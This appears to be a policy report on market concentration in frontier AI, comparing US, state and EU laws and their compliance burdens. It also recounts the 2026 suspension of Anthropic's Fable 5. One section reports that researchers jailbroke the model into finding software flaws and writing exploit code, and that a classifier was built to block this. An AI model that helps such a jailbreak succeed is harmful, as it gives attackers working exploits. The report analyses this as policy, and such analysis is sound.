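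Distribution helps established software companies too. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of large companies preferred to buy AI from suppliers they already used, and Microsoft's assistants were ahead in both office work and coding. By contrast, Menlo's 2025 report found that start-ups earned 63% of the revenue from AI applications overall, and that the coding start-up Cursor had taken customers from Microsoft's GitHub by adding features faster. The difference may again come from the customers surveyed, since very large companies are usually the slowest to change suppliers.

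It is less clear how much data contributes to concentration. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek estimated that the public internet held about 100 trillion words of text, over 50 times as much as the largest training set at the time. But good text is scarcer, and the large technology companies hold enormous private collections of searches, emails and documents. Training on text written by other models reduces the need for private data but takes more computing power, where the same companies also have an advantage. Conversations with users can also improve a model, though Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was minor compared with the cost of training.

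Newcomers also need people who know how to build a frontier model, and most of them already work for the leading companies. Companies used to publish their methods, as Google did with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2023, OpenAI and Google were keeping even the size of their best models secret.

Vipra and Korinek expected these advantages to last only as long as the leaders kept investing. If models learned to improve themselves, the technology would advance faster, and they thought only leaders who invested even more at the outset would keep a lasting advantage. A newcomer would find it very hard to reach a frontier moving this fast, whatever the licensing rules were.

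### What competition authorities have done

Large technology companies have supplied much of the money for independent AI developers. By 2023, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, in Anthropic. There might be fewer independent developers without such investments, but the investments also give the owners of data centres a financial interest in companies that might otherwise compete with them.

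In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors received rights to a share of the developers' profits or revenue and, in some cases, a say in their decisions. The developers committed to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such agreements could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled staff, and costly for the partners to separate. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

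The CMA had raised similar concerns in April 2024, when it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same group of large companies. It then examined several of them under merger law, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. By March 2025 it had closed these cases without requiring any changes. In most, it decided the deal was not a merger under British law, because the investor had not gained enough influence or the company receiving the investment was too small. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at the chatbot developer Inflection as a merger, but concluded the deal would not reduce competition much.

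Since then the ties have multiplied but become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's cloud business before anyone else. A month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Each developer can now choose among several cloud companies, which weakens any one company's hold over it. But the same few investors have stakes in competing developers, so they may gain less if those developers compete on price.

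### Blocking mergers and paying for public computers

The least disruptive remedy is to stop the leaders from buying their competitors. When companies with shares of *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. Under the 2023 guidelines, a merger that raises the HHI by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market is presumed to harm competition, though the companies can try to disprove this. With Menlo's latest shares, a merger of OpenAI's and Google's businesses would add 2 × 31 × 9 = 558. Even if Anthropic bought a supplier with a 1% share, the HHI would rise by 110.

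This would protect the remaining competition but would not create much more. Anthropic went from 12% to 55% of API spending mainly by attracting customers, and American law allows a company to become dominant that way. The index would also miss the purchase of a promising start-up with no sales yet, because buying a company with no market share does not raise the index.

Public computing would deal with one of the causes of concentration. Governments can buy chips and lend them to universities and small companies, as the United States has done on a modest scale since 2024 through the National AI Research Resource pilot. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia processors, cost £225 million, or roughly $300 million. That is about 0.3% of Menlo's estimate of what companies spend on developing models in a year. A computer of that size can help researchers test and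 adapt existing models, but it can't support a serious competitor to Anthropic or OpenAI. A government that paid for one would also have to choose who could use it, which would give officials some of the influence that opponents of licensing fear.

### Jayapal's charters and the separation of clouds from models

Representative Jayapal's framework of October 2026 would restructure the AI industry. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would require a federal charter and let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. AI companies could not run search engines or social networks, or own banks, retailers or drug companies. The framework would also ban exclusive bundling deals, shared directors and companies' ownership of stakes in one another. Lina Khan, the former head of the FTC, has endorsed it. In 2021 Jayapal introduced a bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning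 businesses that gave them a conflict of interest.

Amazon is the clearest example of the case for separating AI infrastructure from AI systems. Its cloud division offers customers other developers' models as well as Amazon's own, and could favour its own by giving rivals higher prices or slower access to new chips. A separate cloud company would have no such motive. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked, confirmed that Amazon's cloud division would have to choose one side and sell the other. The Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banks from investment banks after the crash of 1929, and Congress repealed most of that separation in 1999.

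Separation would not reduce concentration among model developers at first. If Google had to sell its AI business, the new company would start with the same 9% of API spending, and the HHI would still be 4,067. Any benefit would come later, if fairer access to computing power let new developers grow. The new company would also lose Google's money and data centres, which are a large part of why it can compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The ban on cross-ownership could also prevent the kind of investment that helped Anthropic grow. It's unclear how the rules would treat a model developer that built its own data centres, because the framework does not define an AI company or explain how separation would apply to particular corporate structures.

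The two halves of the plan are compatible in principle. The United States combined bank charters with separation for decades and had thousands of banks. A charter can also make separation easier to enforce, since a company that broke the rules could lose its charter.

But they conflict when a new company tries to enter. Separation is supposed to make room for new developers, yet each would need a charter before it could operate. It would also need the approval of Congress once it was worth $1 billion, far less than it would have to spend to challenge the leaders. Established companies could lobby members of Congress against a new competitor, or a minority of senators could delay the vote. This is very close to what Stigler expected an industry to seek from government. The established companies would also need approval, renewed every ten years, but they would have more money, and more customers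 to speak for them.

Concentration would also make the main penalty, revoking a company's charter, hard to use. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes revocation as essentially a corporate death penalty. If OpenAI lost its charter and its API customers moved to the remaining suppliers in proportion to their current shares, Anthropic would have about 80% of the market and the HHI would exceed 6,500. Officials would probably hesitate to revoke a charter with that result, and the companies would know it. Regulators have had the same trouble with banks that were too large to close.

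Congress could avoid most of this conflict by banning the largest companies from owning both clouds and models, without requiring charters. The courts could enforce the ban, and a start-up would not need anyone's permission. If Congress also wanted charters, it could require them only from companies near the frontier, and make an agency grant one, by a fixed deadline, to any applicant that met published standards. Jayapal might object that this would give up much of the public control she wants. Her plan is also meant to protect workers and personal data, and charters would let the government impose those conditions on every company.

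### Antitrust relief in return for open weights

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving the leading companies the antitrust exemption that Sacks opposed instead of breaking them up. Companies could cooperate on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of their models without fear of antitrust penalties. In return, those that used the exemption would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks.

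The schedule matters because businesses hesitate to build on a model that may have no successor. American companies now publish weights when it suits them, and the Institute argues that this uncertainty is a chief reason developers choose Chinese models. Once a model's weights are public, many hosting companies can offer it, and competition among them pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. The Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. They would have to be better than the Chinese alternatives and safe to publish, without giving away the technology that makes their developers' newest models valuable.

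Those conditions probably mean older or smaller models. If each leading model holds first place for a median of seven weeks, about seven others would have led in the year after a model lost it. Its developer would lose relatively little by releasing it then, which makes the bargain easier to accept. The release would also change competition for the best models little, while giving customers with routine work another way to avoid high prices.

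The drawback of the bargain is that it increases cooperation in a market where cooperation is already risky. Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of the API spending that Menlo measured. Staff who met to discuss a security threat could also learn when the other company planned to release its next model, or how short of computing power it was, and both companies could then compete less. Congress could reduce the danger by limiting what staff could discuss and letting antitrust officials attend the meetings or read the records.

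Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails its risk evaluation. If the company kept its antitrust protection, it would have little reason to make its models safe enough to release. If it lost the protection, it might have to stop sharing warnings about attacks just when its models had turned out to be dangerous. Congress could compromise by letting the company keep cooperating on security for a limited time, provided it released a less capable model that passed.

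## Whom the rules bind, and what compliance does to competition

Most of the rules that now bind AI developers require them to publish and report information, not to ask permission. Critics mainly fear powers in bills that Congress has not passed. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026. It omits the MONITOR Act and Representative Jayapal's charters, which would require permission in advance.

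| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Report on each new model; large developers also follow a published safety framework | None | Same rules as closed models |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | As in California | Much as in California, with a new state office in charge | None | Same rules as closed models |
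| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | All such models; extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; above the line, risk testing and incident reports | European Commission can restrict or recall a model | Lighter documentation duties, but only below the line |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, under revision) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Reports; then a framework and yearly audit; then a licensed evaluator | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Releasing weights can require a new report |
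| Senate draft (no text published by mid-September) | The most advanced models | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | Government, subject to challenge in court | No provision reported |
| Anthropic's draft (circulating in Congress) | Very large models whose developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Testing, safety plans and outside evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No provision reported |

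### The laws already passed

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, addresses risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the same figures. Some of SB 53's duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

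Legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped medium-sized developers, and dropping the audits helped the largest ones. The largest companies still carry most of the duties, although the theory of regulatory capture predicts that incumbents will use a law against newcomers.

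New York amended its law in a similar way, replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue line and cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A developer below the revenue line must still publish a report before deploying a new frontier model, covering details such as its intended uses, supported languages and restrictions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The report is probably little work for a company that has just trained such a large model. But the state's new office can make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),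 so the burden could grow.

Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York laws among those the FRONTIER Act is meant to override.

The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold ten times lower than the American ones and has no revenue threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not require approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. As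 a last resort, it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model for cause.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would increase a developer's duties in steps. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

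A developer would count as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It would have to register with the department, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had kept to that framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months.

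The revenue threshold for a large developer is low, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. In practice, spending will determine whether most companies qualify. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), an earlier draft of the bill used $500 million in annual revenue. The change extends the definition to well-funded laboratories with few sales so far.

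Anthropic's draft follows a framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework covers a developer of very large models if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This test would affect potential challengers to the leading companies differently than the FRONTIER Act would.

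Suppose one developer has $100 million in annual revenue and spends $400 million a year on AI. Over three years, it would have $300 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending, which would make it large under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's framework would exempt it. A second developer, with $10 million in revenue and $2 billion in research spending, would fall under Anthropic's framework but have too little revenue for the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

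Anthropic's draft would therefore exempt the first challenger, which supports Amodei's claim that his company's proposals burden companies like his own. But the draft would require outside evaluation for every developer it covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with $600 million in annual revenue would need only an auditor, so a challenger's size determines which bill would burden it less.

Under the registration rule, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the developer would only have to supply facts such as its owners' names and pay a fee, and the registration provisions give officials no grounds for refusing. Only the evaluators would need a licence under the bill.

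Officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. They could therefore exempt smaller companies as computing became cheaper, but could not extend the rules to dangerous models trained with less computing. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the compute threshold over time to cover such models.

A sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". This is a fair description of the top tier. The bottom tier has no revenue or spending threshold, so it could include many more companies as large training runs get cheaper.

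The bill has not become law. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, as part of a larger package, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

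Trahan's version would also override only state laws that are less strict, while the original version would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A single national standard would let a company prepare one set of documents. Separate state rules would make it pay some of the fixed costs again, which is easier for large companies. However, overriding state laws would also remove protections that the federal law might not replace.

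### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". After a preliminary finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

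This power would apply to the lowest tier too, so a small developer exempt from audits could still have to withdraw its model. A provisional order could do serious commercial damage even if the Secretary later dropped it, because forty-five days is over 90% of the median time a leading model stays in first place, which is seven weeks.

Anthropic's draft would make the government persuade a judge first. Only the Commerce Department could ask for an order, and only over a danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would give companies more protection from a biased or careless official, but may delay action in an emergency. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

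In September the Senate negotiators were still deciding how much power to give the government. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a power to block unsafe models. The Commerce Secretary might be able to ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A duty of "reasonable" care can adapt to new risks more easily than a list of requirements, but it makes it harder for a new company to know when it has done enough. An established company can hire lawyers to argue the point, and its own practices may become the standard for what is reasonable.

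None of these powers depends on the political content of a model's output. Officials could still interpret imminent danger too broadly, so the hearings and courts matter as much as the definitions.

### Counting computation or counting money

Revenue and spending thresholds have become popular partly because training compute is an unreliable measure of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that did better than many frontier models at coding in 2024 but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Models of this kind improve when they have more time to work on an answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include the computation they do in that time.

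The count is also hard to define. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and a law must settle whether to include that work and whether to include failed training runs. Two states could give different answers, so the same model might be above the threshold in one and below it in the other. Developers could also arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

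Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate large companies instead of particular models, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. They estimated that only five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. A spending trigger would exempt most start-ups, but could miss a small team that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model. The law would also need to define carefully which spending counts. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its thresholds, so if two companies had the same training budget, the one that spent more on security and evaluation would reach the thresholds slightly sooner.

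### Estimates of the cost

Some of the best-known estimates of the cost of AI rules concern another part of the EU's law, its requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. A 2021 study for the European Commission, by the think tank CEPS and two consulting firms, put the cost of setting up a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated the same year that a business with €10 million in revenue could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which would cut its profit by 40%.

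Researchers at CEPS objected that many companies already had a quality management system and would not have to pay for a new one. The 40% figure also assumes that the business makes a profit of €1 million. The €400,000 cost is 4% of its revenue. The CEPS researchers were defending their own study, and the Center's parent organisation has received money from technology companies.

These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of checking whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. That work requires scarce specialists and a lot of computing power. The leading developers already do much of it voluntarily, so a law adds to their costs only where it requires more than they already do.

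### Where the burden falls

To see what a threshold does, suppose that complying with a law costs every covered company $10 million a year, whatever its size.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no threshold | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | None |
| $500 million | 2% | None |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

The threshold removes the smallest company's compliance costs, but a company with $501 million in revenue pays $10 million more than one with $500 million. If each keeps 10% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, the smaller company makes $50 million and the larger one about $40 million. A company that crosses the threshold must reach $600 million in revenue before it makes as much profit as it did at $500 million.

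Few companies would stop growing to avoid this. Many AI developers lose money, and their investors care more about growth than about this year's profit. The cliff is also lower under the California and New York laws than in the example, because developers below the revenue line already have to publish some reports. Legislators could lower it further by adding duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act does, or by giving companies longer to prepare. The bill would allow 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, which seems short for hiring an auditor and writing a framework.

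Measuring compliance costs as a percentage of revenue can be misleading for companies funded mainly by investors. A developer might qualify as large under the FRONTIER Act with $20 million in annual revenue and $350 million in annual spending on AI. A $10 million compliance cost would be half its revenue but less than 3% of its spending, and its investors would be very unlikely to withdraw over that cost alone.

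Delay could matter more than paperwork. None of the measures in the table is known to require a fixed wait before release, but the 30 days that Hassabis proposed would take up 61% of a seven-week lead. Whether a company would lose that much of its lead depends on whether its rivals also had to wait. If a developer finished a model seven weeks before its rival and both waited 30 days, the developer would still reach the market seven weeks ahead. If the rival were exempt or sold its models abroad, the lead would shrink to 19 days.

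If all regulated companies must wait equally long, the wait does more to help exempt and foreign rivals catch up than to protect the leader. A newcomer suffers if it has to wait longer than established companies, or if it runs out of money while waiting.

### When an open-weight developer crosses the line

In the EU, a provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, unless training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, it has the same duties as a closed provider. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's, so the model can be in the EU's most heavily regulated category but outside California's rules.

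A small open developer that crossed the 10²⁶ threshold would have far fewer obligations in the United States. If its revenue were below $500 million, California and New York would mainly require it to report on each new model. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that several states wanted to make developers liable for harm done by people who altered their models, which could deter open release. California's SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers, according to Latham & Watkins.

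The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification". If the release called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, a developer that had already reported on the closed version would have to publish another report, but it would not need permission to release the weights. The bill defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy the model, so a proper assessment would have to consider what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

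Two details of the bill affect open developers in opposite ways. The bill requires a safety framework to protect only "nonpublic" weights from theft, so a developer would not have to guard weights it had already published. This avoids a problem in Amodei's June proposal. But the bill's exception for publicly available information does not cover information available only from foundation models, the bill's term for generalist models. An open developer may therefore be unable to use the exception by showing that someone else's open model already gives the same dangerous answer. That would make it harder to compare the new model with what people can already do.

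### Who answers for an altered model

Fine-tuning takes so little computation that compute is a poor guide to who should be responsible for a modified model. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than almost any fine-tuner uses.

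The rule protects a small business that adapts a model to its own work. But somebody who removed a model's refusals using a thousandth of the original computation would also not become a provider, and the original developer would have no control over the altered copy. Other laws, including criminal law, might still apply to that person.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Under the act, if someone unconnected with the developer has modified a model, the developer can describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is sensible, but it means officials will learn less about accidents with open models than with closed ones.

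The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It says a model's computation includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts towards a fine-tuner's total, a law firm that lightly adapted an open frontier model could become a frontier developer and have to report on the result. Congress probably doesn't intend this, and could prevent it by counting only the computation that each company does itself.

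Unless an emergency order under the bill said otherwise, it would also cover models made by changing the original model's weights or trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them, so a hospital independently running its own copy could probably continue. Officials could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but they would need another legal power to act against most of the people who already had one.

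### European privacy law and small suppliers

Evidence from other fields can help show whether compliance costs reduce competition. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. They recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date. These suppliers provide advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many collect personal data.

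One week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among the suppliers, measured by the HHI, rose by 17%, enough to take an HHI of 2,000 to 2,340. Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, and Google's and Facebook's services gained relative share.

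The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect on advertising suppliers lasted. The fall in the first week was so sudden that it is hard to attribute to anything but the law. The recovery is harder to explain. Websites may have found ways to comply, or they may have decided that regulators would not punish them.

The GDPR applied to small companies as well as large ones, so it resembles an AI law with no threshold more than it resembles SB 53. But the cost to suppliers was probably not the only cause of market concentration. Websites could be responsible for how their suppliers used data, which gave them a reason to prefer companies they trusted to comply. A threshold in an AI law would not prevent a similar reaction. A hospital worried about liability might choose a famous developer that had passed an audit over a small one that was exempt. Small developers might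 then want audits that the law did not require.

### Official recognition of credit-rating agencies

The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators closely resemble credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies in its rules for financial firms. Other regulators did the same, which gave borrowers a strong reason to pay for ratings from a recognised agency.

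The SEC had no published standards for recognition at first, and its staff looked for agencies that investors already used widely. Newcomers found this test nearly impossible to meet, because investors had little reason to use an unrecognised agency. The SEC later recognised a few more agencies, but mergers had reduced the total to three by the start of 2003: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The economist Lawrence White and others blamed the system for keeping competitors out.

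In 2006 Congress set out what a rating agency had to show to be recognised, including three years in business, and gave the SEC 90 days to decide on an application. By late 2008 there were ten recognised agencies, but more than a decade later the three largest still accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings. Smaller agencies did better in some parts of the market. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the financial crisis began soon after the reform. Still, the comparison suggests that making entry easier may not help newcomers much once investors and contracts have come to rely on the established agencies.

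The lesson applies more directly to AI evaluators than to AI developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to buy a service that only licensed organisations could sell, much as borrowers needed recognised ratings. The market would also be much smaller, with perhaps a handful of customers. If an evaluator had four clients paying equal fees, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income, giving it a good reason not to offend any of them.

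The bill has some protection against this. An evaluator would send its reports to the government at the same time as to the developer, and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. Congress's auditors would study barriers to entry in the evaluation market every year. But the bill would also protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. That would encourage organisations to enter the market but give them less reason to be careful.

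### The first medical device of its kind

Prior approval is the rule critics fear most, and medical devices provide better evidence on it than privacy law does. American companies must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling high-risk devices such as new heart implants. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern compared approval times for the first device of each type with those for later ones.

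The first company with a new type of high-risk device waited 34% longer for approval than later ones, or an extra 7.2 months, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern estimated that the extra delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device. This may be because they found the cost harder to bear, but they may also have had less money for research or other reasons to enter an established market.

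Approval became considerably faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted. Novel technology did not seem to explain the longer waits.

This comparison is uncertain because AI differs from medical devices. An extra 7.2 months is about 31 weeks, more than four times the median lead of a frontier model, so the same delay would do far more commercial damage to an AI company. But AI examiners might be able to use the same tests for many models, whereas a heart implant and an artificial hip need different trials. The companies whose models raise new questions are also usually the largest, so incumbents would often face the extra wait for going first. A challenger with a similar model a few months later could benefit from the questions the incumbents had already settled.

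Stern's finding on guidelines is probably the most useful for anyone designing an approval system. If the agency published its tests and pass marks before accepting applications, a newcomer could prepare for them as well as an established company. Publishing the tests would be difficult for AI, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test, and a detailed biological test could help an attacker. The agency could instead publish the standard and scoring method while keeping the questions secret.

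## How governments have used power over model releases

In June 2026 the US government took a leading model off the market without a published test, and without any law written for AI.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against being misused for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding and repairing software weaknesses. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

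At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

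The letter gave no details of the danger, but officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

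If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because attackers could have used other models to do the same thing. But the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that issued the letter, told a House committee that the government had evaluated the risks itself, according to S&P Global (2026). The answers it quotes do not include the evaluation's findings.

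Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. It also said that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the researchers thought the old safeguards were extremely strong, it's hard to see why the model had to be withdrawn.

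On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead.

In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to some new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

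Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That could mean almost anything, including control over the model's answers about politics, a kind of condition that critics of licensing fear. None of Anthropic's published commitments concerns political content, and the only changes it described were to the cybersecurity safeguards. But a competitor could not tell from Lutnick's post what its own model would need to do.

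### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The government acted under export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these notices to tell individual companies confidentially that they now need a licence for certain exports. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

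The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department also cited a broader law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but that law doesn't settle whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

A user in Paris who asks Fable a question receives text but not the model's weights. The rules treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

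Commerce could answer that access lets foreign companies copy much of a model's ability by distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from a program's machine-readable version, which the rules on release do not cover. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That reasoning would apply better to a request for help with a weapon than to a ban on the whole model. The essay concludes that the legal basis was new and uncertain.

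The weights themselves probably count as technology, so it would be easier to treat sending them to a foreigner as an export. But the rules exempt software that has already been widely distributed, which gives developers a plausible defence once they have published a model's weights. Export controls are therefore an awkward way to regulate AI. They fit hosted services badly, and may stop applying to open weights just when the developer loses control of them.

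A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. Kessler testified that no other department had reviewed the order and that no such review was required, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences.

### Punishment or caution

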